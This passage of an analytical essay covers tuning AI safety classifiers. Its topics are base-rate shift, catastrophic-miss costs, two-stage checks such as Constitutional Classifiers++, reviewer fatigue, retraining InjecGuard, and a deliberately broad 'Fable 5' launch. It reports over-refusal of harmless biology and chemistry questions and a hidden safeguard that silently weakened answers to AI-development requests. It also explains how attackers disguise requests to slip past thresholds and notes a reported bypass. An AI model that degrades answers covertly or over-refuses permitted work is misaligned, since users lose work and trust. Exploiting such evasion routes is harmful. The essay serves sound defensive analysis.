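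The operator also needs to know the new base rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes two leading ways to estimate it without labels. The first generalises the Rogan–Gladen correction to several categories. The second starts from the old base rate, corrects every probability as above, takes the average as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. The second method requires a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate classifier.

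All of these methods assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this case prior probability shift. Unfamiliar harmless messages break the assumption because they change the distribution of harmless inputs. A score of 2.27 is ten times as common among harmful messages as among familiar harmless ones. If unfamiliar harmless messages score one standard deviation higher than familiar ones, and harmful messages' scores stay the same, a score of 2.27 is only 1.7 times as common among harmful messages as among unfamiliar harmless ones.

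Correcting the threshold for the base rate can increase false alarms if unfamiliar messages have distorted the estimate of that rate. In the previous section, the arrival of unfamiliar messages led an operator to estimate that 0.56% of traffic was harmful when the true figure was 0.01%. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, that estimate lowers the calculated best threshold from 2.27 to 0.92. At 0.92, the classifier would flag 18% of familiar harmless messages and 53% of unfamiliar ones, for a total of about 196,000 false alarms per million messages instead of 16,000. The operator should have raised the threshold to 3.15 for unfamiliar messages and kept it at 2.27 for familiar ones.

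### If a miss could be catastrophic

*'Access versus catastrophe'* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests found Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The reasoning behind Anthropic's "safety margin" is that if a single miss could contribute to thousands of deaths, annoying even a great many users seems minor by comparison.

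The argument can be strong, but it depends heavily on guesswork, as an invented example shows. Suppose one in a million of the harmful requests that the classifier misses leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people, so each miss causes 0.1 deaths on average. If a life is worth $10 million and a false alarm wastes $1 of someone's time, a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, and the classifier should flag 51% of harmless messages. But nobody can estimate the chance of an attack to within a factor of a thousand, and if it is one in a billion instead, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the classifier should flag 1.2% of them.

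Attackers can also try more than once, which strengthens the case for a low threshold. Someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 93% chance of getting at least one through at a threshold of 2.27, compared with 11% at 0.73. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure, but a classifier that stops three quarters of single attempts, as this one does at 2.27, is weak protection against a persistent person.

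Uncertainty about how bad a miss is favours, on its own, a low threshold. If there is a 90% chance that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and a 10% chance that it is as bad as a million, the average is about 101,000, and the best threshold is about 0.73. Critics can reply that such uncertain estimates don't justify blocking so much. Their more convincing argument is that the threshold then depends almost entirely on the worst case, for which there is the least evidence.

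Drummond and Holte (2005) recommend comparing classifiers over a range of costs when the costs are uncertain, and operators can compare thresholds in the same way. The table gives the total cost per million messages, measured in false alarms:

| Cost of a miss | Threshold 2.27 | Threshold 1.50 | Threshold 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 233,000 |
| 10,000 | 244,000 | 134,000 | 244,000 |
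| 100,000 | 2,331,000 | 735,000 | 349,000 |

The middle threshold, 1.50, never has more than about twice the loss of the best of the three, whereas each of the others can have nearly seven times the loss of the best. This makes 1.50 a reasonable choice for someone who considers all three rows possible and wants to avoid a very bad mistake. Someone who minimises the equally weighted average loss across the rows would still choose 0.73, because the last row dominates that average.

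A second reply is that false alarms add up over a user's messages. At a threshold of 0.73, a harmless user who sends ten messages has a 93% chance of at least one flag. A vaccine researcher might then give up the tool entirely, which is far worse than ten times the nuisance of one flag. Some of the lost work might have saved lives, so a fair calculation has to include deaths caused by false alarms too.

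*Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows how unevenly safeguards can reduce a model's performance. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93% to 56% with its safeguards on. The safeguards had much less effect on a broad test of agents, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 22.0% of all tasks, including those that went to a weaker model.

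A false alarm can also do more harm when the user doesn't know about it, because they may trust a worse answer instead of rewording the request or using another tool. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it "made the wrong tradeoff" on Fable 5's safeguards for AI development and that it would make them visible.

Finally, blocked users may go elsewhere. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* suggests that repeated false alarms drive people to workarounds, though it gives no measurements. Harmless users may settle for weaker tools, or for ones with fewer safeguards. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, blocking them prevents little harm, so a miss matters less. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 offers help unavailable elsewhere is a good answer to this for now, but it will no longer hold when other models catch up. The case for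 a very low threshold should then weaken, unless those models' developers block the same requests.

### Separate thresholds for domains and verified users

A single threshold is rarely best for every kind of message. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment loses $20 in goodwill, refusing a fraudulent one gains $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above 2%. A harm classifier could similarly use a lower threshold for biological weapons than for insults.

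The best threshold for a domain also depends on its scores and its base rate, which can shift the threshold in opposite directions. In the running example, if one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold for unfamiliar messages is 3.15. The classifier then flags 1.6% of the harmless messages and catches 44% of the harmful ones. But harmful requests may be more common in a sensitive subject such as biology. If one message in 1,000 is harmful there, the best threshold falls to 2, which raises the false alarm rate to 16% and the hit rate to 84%. A high false alarm rate among biologists therefore does not prove that their threshold is too low.

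Each domain needs its own calibration data, so guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% in ten domains would take about 30,000 harmless examples. Schwarz points out that developers should also test the new threshold on examples they didn't use to set it, since otherwise they have only fitted it to one benchmark.

The operator must also decide which domain a message belongs to, and attackers can exploit that decision. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that bad actors already disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research. If wording alone determines the threshold, an attacker will choose words that trigger the most lenient one. Raising the threshold for unfamiliar messages to 3.33 would restore their false alarm rate to 1%. But anyone who could make a harmful request look unfamiliar without changing its score would then get through 63% of the time instead of 25%.

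Users can disguise what they write more easily than who they are, so identity checks are harder to cheat. Suppose missing one harmful request is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, but harmful requests are a hundred times rarer among verified researchers than among other users. The best threshold for the researchers is then 2.27 instead of 0.73, which lowers their false alarm rate from 23% to 1.2%. Anthropic plans a similar approach for biology, with trusted access for vetted researchers.

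Verified accounts can be stolen, and a malicious expert might do much more damage than an amateur with the same answer. If a miss among verified users does ten times as much harm, their best threshold is only 1.50. The classifier would then flag 7% of their harmless messages and 93% of their harmful ones, compared with 99% of harmful messages from everyone else.

Fairness is difficult because an operator can't usually give everyone both the same threshold and the same false alarm rate. A single threshold treats equal scores equally, but it flags harmless biologists more often than other harmless users. Equalizing the false alarm rates requires different thresholds, which may let more harm through in the domain where harm is worst. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) combines a limit on one kind of error with a requirement for similar error rates across groups. Such methods can find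 the best thresholds only after someone has decided which rates should be equal.

Verified access also favours people with recognised employers and the right documents. A student or an independent researcher may ask the same harmless questions as a university scientist but have no way to qualify. An operator that relies on verification to make a low threshold tolerable should measure false alarms among unverified specialists separately, because the low threshold affects them most.

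## Abstaining, second checks and human review

When an input unlike the training data gets a high harm score, the system can decline to judge it, pass it to a better classifier or ask a person to read it instead of blocking it immediately. On Fable 5, the system hands the request to a weaker model. Each alternative adds another detector, which makes its own errors.

### Two measures of unfamiliarity

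To abstain, a classifier needs a score for unfamiliarity as well as one for harm. One approach measures distance. The guard in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) represents each text x as a list of numbers, f(x), by averaging the activations of its second-to-last layer over all the tokens. The developers calculate the average list, μ, for safe training texts and another for unsafe ones. The Mahalanobis distance from a new text to either average is

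d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies in the training data and which numbers vary together. A difference of 5 counts as five units in a direction where the training texts have a standard deviation of 1, but as one unit where the standard deviation is 5. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the guard treats the text as unfamiliar.

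The energy score uses the classifier's raw scores instead. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the formula, which with the temperature setting at its usual value of 1 is

E(x) = −log Σ e^(z_k)

where z_k is the raw score for label k. Familiar inputs should have low energy and unfamiliar ones high energy. The knitting pattern described earlier, with raw scores of −6 and −4, got the same 88% probability of being an attack as a text with scores of 4 and 6. But its energy is 3.9 and the other text's is −6.1, so a guard could abstain on the knitting pattern and still flag a text that fits "encoded attack" well.

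Energy does not help when a classifier extends a trend too far. In an earlier example, the log-odds of harm rose by 0.5 with each technical term, and no training text had more than ten terms. If the raw score for "harmless" is always 0, a text with ten terms has an energy of −1.3, and a harmless manual with 40 terms has an energy of −16. By this measure, the manual is more familiar than anything in the training data. A distance score that included the number of technical terms would show that the manual is unusual.

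Neither score helps much with false alarms caused by trigger words. Security documentation full of words like "ignore" and "override" may be close to the average attack and have a high raw score for "attack", so it would count as familiar on both measures. Abstention is better suited to text that resembles neither the harmful nor the harmless training examples.

### False alarms about unfamiliarity

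If developers set the unfamiliarity threshold so that 1% of familiar texts exceed it, the system will abstain on about 10,000 of every million familiar messages. Running the unfamiliarity test only on messages the harm classifier flagged can save work. In the earlier mixture, with 5% unfamiliar messages, the classifier raised about 9,500 false alarms on familiar messages and 4,600 on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the test catches 80% of the unfamiliar false alarms and 1% of the familiar ones. About 3,800 harmless messages would then go to a second check, and the system would still block the other 10,300.

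That 80% may be optimistic for text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliarity scores to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. On 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for ordinary distance. If the Mahalanobis distances for each group followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the safe texts would catch less than half of the toxic ones.

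The paper's own method, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and measures how a new text relates to its nearest neighbours among them. On two collections of offensive posts, it caught 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 2.0% and 3.5% of the safe ones. The best alternatives flagged 75% and 62% of the safe ones.

However, T3 treats unfamiliar text as a threat, which is the opposite of abstaining. The main tests could not measure how often this causes false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text, because the safe test prompts came from the same general collections as the training prompts. T3's AUROC on harmful text about code was 0.996, but a detector that flagged everything about code might have done as well. OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look dangerous, is a more relevant test. T3 cut needless refusals there by 75% compared with traditional methods.

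An operator could use a score like T3's to decide which messages need a second check. Letting unfamiliar messages through without one would be risky, since attackers can make a request look unfamiliar.

### When two checks share their errors

Suppose a first classifier that uses little compute flags 10% of harmless inputs, and a better second classifier, used alone, flags 0.1%. The system blocks an input only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the combined false alarm rate is 10% × 0.1% = 0.01%, or 100 per million harmless inputs. If the first classifier flags every harmless input that the second would flag, the combined rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 per million. In that case, the combination still produces 99% fewer false alarms than the first classifier alone, but no fewer than the second alone.

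Unfamiliar inputs can make errors overlap even if the two classifiers err independently within each kind of input. In this invented mixture, the average rates are still 10% and 0.1%:

| Harmless inputs | Share | First classifier flags | Second classifier flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 8% | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | 48% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.029% |

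The combined rate is about three times what you would calculate from the averages, and 87% of the false alarms come from the unfamiliar 5% of inputs. Two classifiers trained on the same data could share even more false alarms, because both may make mistakes where that data has gaps.

A second check can also reject correct flags. If the first classifier catches 95% of harmful inputs and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Developers therefore usually give the first classifier a low threshold and rely on the second to reject most false alarms.

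### Escalation in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's researchers describe a system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe reads the model's activations during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of being refused at once. The system then combines the two raw scores:

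final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second stage's decision therefore still depends partly on the probe's score. If the probe gives a harmless exchange a score of 6 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is 1.5, which would still cause a refusal at a threshold of 0.

The researchers also tried to prevent false alarms caused by single tokens. The probe produces a new score at every token of a reply, so one odd token could stop a harmless answer. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.1, well below a threshold of 0. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 would exceed the threshold. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

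The probe's training method penalises brief mistakes heavily by weighting the error at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score there. If a harmless reply has one position with a score of 3 and 99 positions with a score of −3, the high score gets about 80% of the weight. This makes sense because a single flag would block the rest of the reply. The weighting also lets the probe give a low score to the harmless opening of a reply that later becomes harmful.

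In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. But the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so much of the apparent improvement may come from differences between the two studies. A single classifier that read whole exchanges refused 0.038%, and an earlier two-stage system refused 0.036%, both less than the final system.

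The two stages of the earlier system may have shared errors. The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, yet the combined flag rate was almost equal to that of a single strong classifier. If the stages had flagged traffic independently, the combined rate should have been about a tenth of the single classifier's. This suggests that the first stage escalated most of what the second would have flagged, although the two systems used different strong classifiers and some of the flags were presumably correct. The clear gain was a reduction in computation by a factor of 5.4.

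The probe and the external classifier in the final system agreed with each other less than two external classifiers did, so combining them should cancel out more errors. But the researchers measured this agreement on attempted attacks, so it is weak evidence about harmless inputs. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

The 0.05% refusal rate in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any harmful ones, although the paper describes it as the rate "on harmless queries". Because harmful queries are presumably rare, the average false alarm rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%, and it is lower if some flags were correct. The rate may be much higher for specialists. If scientists sent 1% of the queries and received half of the flags, the system would flag 2.5% of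 their queries, 50 times the overall rate.

### Reviewers who miss rare cases

Human reviewers can understand context that a classifier overlooks, but their thresholds for flagging something also shift when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, as described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

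Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal screening and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

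People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion c was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger changes in criterion, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average. Based on 60 participants, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If mind wandering is the main cause, shorter work shifts might help more than advice to be less strict.

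A stricter criterion can be right, because the best threshold rises as targets become rarer. But missing a cancer is usually much worse than taking an unnecessary second look, and the same may be true of missing a weapons request.

### Reviewers who widen the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When the share of dots from the blue end of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first study had only 21 participants, but the effect appeared again when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people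 called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue.

The researchers found the same widening with harder judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In a task closer to reviewing AI requests, participants decided whether to allow proposed scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

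In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects with the same dots and the same 51 people. Participants learned whether each answer was right in one condition but not in the other. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, they called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their d′ stayed about the same.

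A plausible explanation is that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict and try to correct for it. People with feedback learn that blue dots are rare and that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they become stricter. Later experiments fit this only partly:

| Task | Effect of rarity with feedback | Effect of rarity without feedback |
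|---|---|---|
| Blue and purple dots | Stricter | Looser |
| Rounded and bumpy shapes | Stricter | Looser, unless the feedback condition came first |
| Finding a T among Ls | More misses | More false alarms |
| Abnormal blood cells | Stricter | Little or no change |

The shapes come from a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 48 people. The letter results come from *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), which tested 106 people with feedback and 98 without. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested novices and medical professionals on the blood cells, and the professionals' criterion moved less than the novices'. That paper also reviews three studies in which people without feedback judged whether two photographs showed the same person. One found a looser criterion, one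 found a small shift in that direction and one found no reliable change.

Their review suggests that it matters whether people get feedback, know the base rate, and have a clear standard for the category. People miss more targets when they learn from feedback or instructions that targets are rare. They are most likely to widen the category when they get neither and its boundary is vague, as it is for "blue" or "unethical".

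People who review flagged AI requests could have either problem. If they know that 99 of every 100 flags are false, they may dismiss a real threat. If they must judge whether a biology question is "concerning" and rarely learn the outcome of their decisions, they may gradually start to count more ordinary questions as concerning. None of these experiments tested people who review AI requests, so operators should measure whether their own reviewers become more likely to miss threats or to flag ordinary questions.

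### Responding to frequent false alarms

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. In an experiment published in 1995 by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, about 90% of students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. Only 0.74% of the flags in the running example are correct, so someone who responded this way would act on fewer than one in a hundred. The effect may be weaker in practice, because a reviewer who reads each message has more information than the flag alone.

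Reviewers sometimes reject correct flags. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of these, an AI system acting as the first reader had marked the cancer and the second reader dismissed the mark. The missed cancers were mostly small or subtle, so fatigue was not necessarily the reason. In the other 32 readings, both readers missed the cancer.

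### Running a review queue

Reviewers should judge a message before they see the classifier's score or another reviewer's decision. Partos's experiment showed that people who expect more targets report more of them, and a label such as "high risk: bioweapons" could have the same effect. Mixing in unflagged messages also stops reviewers from assuming the classifier flagged everything they see.

However, blind review does not make errors independent, because two people may find the same case hard. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other often missed it too. A second reviewer, like a second classifier, helps most when they make different mistakes from the first.

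Including cases with known answers can reveal a reviewer's errors and may correct them. Airports already do this by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and telling screeners when they have found one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) added known targets to a letter search, either scattered among 250 ordinary trials or in a block halfway through. Both methods helped the 102 participants find more of the real targets, and false alarm rates stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the known cases. Known biology cases may therefore do little to improve reviewers' judgement of cyberattack requests.

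Adding known harmful cases can also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe added images with targets to raise their share from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read every image. In their more realistic experiment, both hits and false alarms rose, with no convincing gain in d′. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tested seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these also raised false alarms.

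An operator worried that reviewers will start to judge too many inputs harmful should therefore give them some known harmless cases, especially unfamiliar ones, and tell them when they get those wrong. Full feedback kept the category from widening in the dot experiment, but Lyu and colleagues caution that the effect of occasional feedback is unknown.

Suppose a daily queue holds 1,000 flagged messages, of which seven or eight are harmful. The operator adds 100 known harmful messages, 100 known harmless ones and 200 drawn at random from unflagged traffic. This gives reviewers 40% more work and raises the share of harmful messages in the queue from 0.75% to about 8%. If a reviewer marks five of the known harmless messages as harmful, their false alarm rate on such messages is probably between 2% and 11%. The operator can estimate the reviewer's hit rate in the same way from the known harmful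 messages.

Only the queue's random sample can reveal new kinds of harm that the classifier fails to flag. But 200 messages are far too few to find the running example's 25 misses among 990,000 unflagged messages. If none of the 200 is harmful, the operator can conclude only that harm makes up less than about 1.5% of unflagged traffic. Pooling results from many days can lower that limit, and an operator who suspects misses in one subject should sample more heavily from it.

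## Retraining a classifier that blocks too much: Claude Fable 5 and other cases

Retraining changes a classifier's scores, which raising the threshold does not, so it can lower the false alarm rate without lowering the hit rate. In the running example, raising the threshold to 3.33 reduces false alarms on unfamiliar messages from 9.2% to 1% but also reduces the hit rate from 75% to 37%. If retraining instead lowers the average score of these messages from 1 to 0 and leaves the average for harmful messages at 3, the false alarm rate also falls to 1% but the hit rate stays at 75%.

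Retraining works only if it lowers the scores of harmless messages more than those of harmful ones. Suppose the unfamiliar messages are about biology, and retraining lowers the score of every biology message by one standard deviation. The false alarm rate again falls to 1%. But harmful biology messages now average 2 instead of 3, so the classifier catches only 37% of them, the same as if the operator had raised the threshold for biology to 3.33. A developer who measured only false alarms could not distinguish this outcome from successful retraining.

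A retrained classifier also needs a new threshold, because the old one was set for the old classifier's scores. The developer should choose the new threshold using harmless examples held out of training.

### Which examples to add

Ordinary harmless text is the easiest training data to add. A classifier learns from it what most traffic looks like, but little of it resembles the harmful category, so it does little to correct a misleading cue. Hard negatives correct such cues better because they are harmless examples chosen to resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about toxins. Pairing each one with a harmful request on the same topic helps further, as it did for Schwarz's probes, which learned to separate matched pairs.

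Hard negatives, which are harmless examples containing alarming words, can't replace ordinary text in training. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that a guard whose harmless training examples were all hard negatives gave near-maximum scores to 7–11% of ordinary prompts.

A classifier's own mistakes are a good source of hard negatives. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default, partly to reduce false positives, according to its launch post for Fable 5. The company also asks users to report mistaken blocks. These reports are skewed because users complain about false alarms, but attackers don't report the harmful requests that got through. Retraining on these reports alone would push the classifier towards flagging less, even if it hadn't been flagging too much.

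A third method, outlier exposure, is for text that resembles neither class. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed it in 2018. The developer adds a large collection of unrelated text and trains the classifier to be undecided about it. For a classifier with two labels, the quantity to minimise is

loss on labelled examples + λ × average of −½[log p(harmful) + log p(harmless)] over the unrelated text

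The second term is smallest when both probabilities are 50%, and λ sets its weight. The knitting pattern from an earlier example, which got an 88% probability of being an encoded attack, would move towards 50%. This would prevent a false alarm only if the new score fell below the threshold. Labelling the unrelated text "harmless" would lower its score further, but it would also train the classifier to treat strange text as harmless, and attackers can write such text on purpose.

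### How InjecGuard lost its trigger words

Li and Liu used a form of hard negatives to repair their injection detector, InjecGuard. They had already fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, to find those it wrongly treated as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and had a language model check them. They added the texts to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

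| Training | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 25% | 21% | 70% |
| Original data and corrective texts, from scratch | 11% | 15% | 72% |
| Original data and 435 extra examples, mostly attacks | 36% | 19% | 76% |
| The same, then further training on corrective texts | 32% | 18% | 75% |
| The same with corrective texts, from scratch | 13% | 14% | 77% |

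The corrective texts made up less than 2% of the harmless training data, yet they cut false alarms on NotInject by almost two thirds, from 36% to 13%, while the detector caught slightly more attacks. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, raising the threshold instead to reach the same 13% would have cut the share of attacks caught from 76% to about 47%.

Starting from scratch made a large difference. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing detector on the corrective texts, it still flagged 32% of NotInject, possibly because it had already learned to rely on its trigger words and a little extra training was not enough to undo that. They also tried a published method for reducing a model's reliance on such shortcuts. It reduced false alarms on NotInject to about the same level, but the share of attacks caught fell to 66%.

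The improvement on NotInject probably overstates how much the method would help real users. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the corrective texts and the NotInject sentences from the same prompt, so the detector was trained on text very similar to the test. Checking vocabulary one entry at a time also can't reveal a cue that consists of a format, or of a word combined with a subject. InjecGuard still flagged 14% of ordinary harmless text, far too much for a public service. The paper's headline improvement of 30.8% is relative to the average accuracy of the best earlier open detector, and equals a gain of about 20 percentage points.

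### Changing the rules instead of the examples

Some classifiers learn from examples that a developer labels or generates according to a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution. If the rules require blocking biology, the giraffe question is a positive example, so adding hard negatives would not stop the classifier from blocking it. The developer has to rewrite the rules, relabel or regenerate the data, and retrain.

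A rewrite can therefore reduce blocking by making the classifier better at recognising what the rules forbid, or by making the rules forbid less. Fable 5's safeguards changed in both ways during 2026, and the published figures often combine the two effects.

### A deliberately broad launch

Users were complaining about Anthropic's classifiers before Fable 5. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 GitHub reports in April 2026 of blocks on apparently harmless work, including prompts in Russian and teaching material on cybersecurity. Calculating a false alarm rate would also require the number of harmless requests that went through.

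Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, which it released only to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. The company said at the time that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

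Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons. Anthropic said it now blocks more because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

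The launch post puts "most requests related to biology and chemistry" within the scope of the block. That covers the Gibbs phase rule question from the anonymous June test, which had seemed to be an error when the policy was thought to cover only biology. It also covers most of the other blocks in that test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which included 9 of 15 questions on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. The classifier blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, so its false alarm rate on such questions was probably below 7%. It seems to have kept to its broad topics fairly well and showed little sign of reacting to unfamiliar subjects in general.

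Users still found the results absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting a response from a weaker model. The same question soon worked normally.

A fourth safeguard caused more anger. When a request seemed to be about developing frontier language models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune. Within two days, the company apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with one that visibly switched these requests to Opus 4.8.

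In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic argued that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can target requests more narrowly. In a longer copy of the statement, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that making the safeguards visible would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. The argument makes sense, because an attacker who sees every block learns something from each attempt. But an honest user also learns from a visible block that the answer came from a weaker model.

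### What the safety margin buys

The classifier's intended scope is harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve either good or bad purposes). Anthropic's "safety margin" extends beyond that scope to probably harmless requests. Blocking a question about econometrics falls outside both and is a plain error. Outsiders can seldom tell a block in the margin from an error, because Anthropic's diagrams show the margin as a band without listing what falls inside it.

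The margin is partly a defence against jailbreaks, many of which disguise a request just enough to get past the classifier. If the boundary lies well short of the dangerous requests, a weak disguise may let only harmless requests through. Suppose, in the running example, that a disguise lowers a harmful message's score by one standard deviation. Lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 0.73 then raises the share of disguised harmful messages the classifier catches from 37% to 90%, but it also raises the share of familiar harmless messages it flags from 1% to 23%.

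This defence was tested almost immediately. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic said the method had only got through to requests within the margin. It also said that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that all the models it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit.

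When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Retraining had moved the trade-off in the opposite direction from InjecGuard's, so the classifier caught more of one kind of attack but raised more false alarms elsewhere.

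Critics have a good argument that if weaker models can do what the technique allowed, blocking it on Fable 5 prevents little harm, while the extra false alarms affect ordinary programmers. Anthropic could reply that a technique that achieves little today may lead to one that achieves more, and that the government's response had given any reported bypass serious consequences. The second reason concerns keeping the model available more than preventing attacks.

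### The August biology update

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses were exempt, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then created new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

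After the retraining, most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology reached Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

If fallbacks fell by 85% and the mix of traffic stayed the same, at least 85% of the fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic no longer blocks. Some of these may be requests that the company still wants to block but now misses, but probably far more are requests it now considers acceptable. If so, most biology fallbacks at launch were false alarms by the standards Anthropic adopted two months later.

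Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, gives 85% as the reduction in how often the safeguards fire on harmless elementary biology and medical questions, whereas the August figure covers all biology-related fallbacks, including those for professional research. Both figures could be 85% only if research requests were a tiny share of the total or also became much less likely to trigger a fallback.

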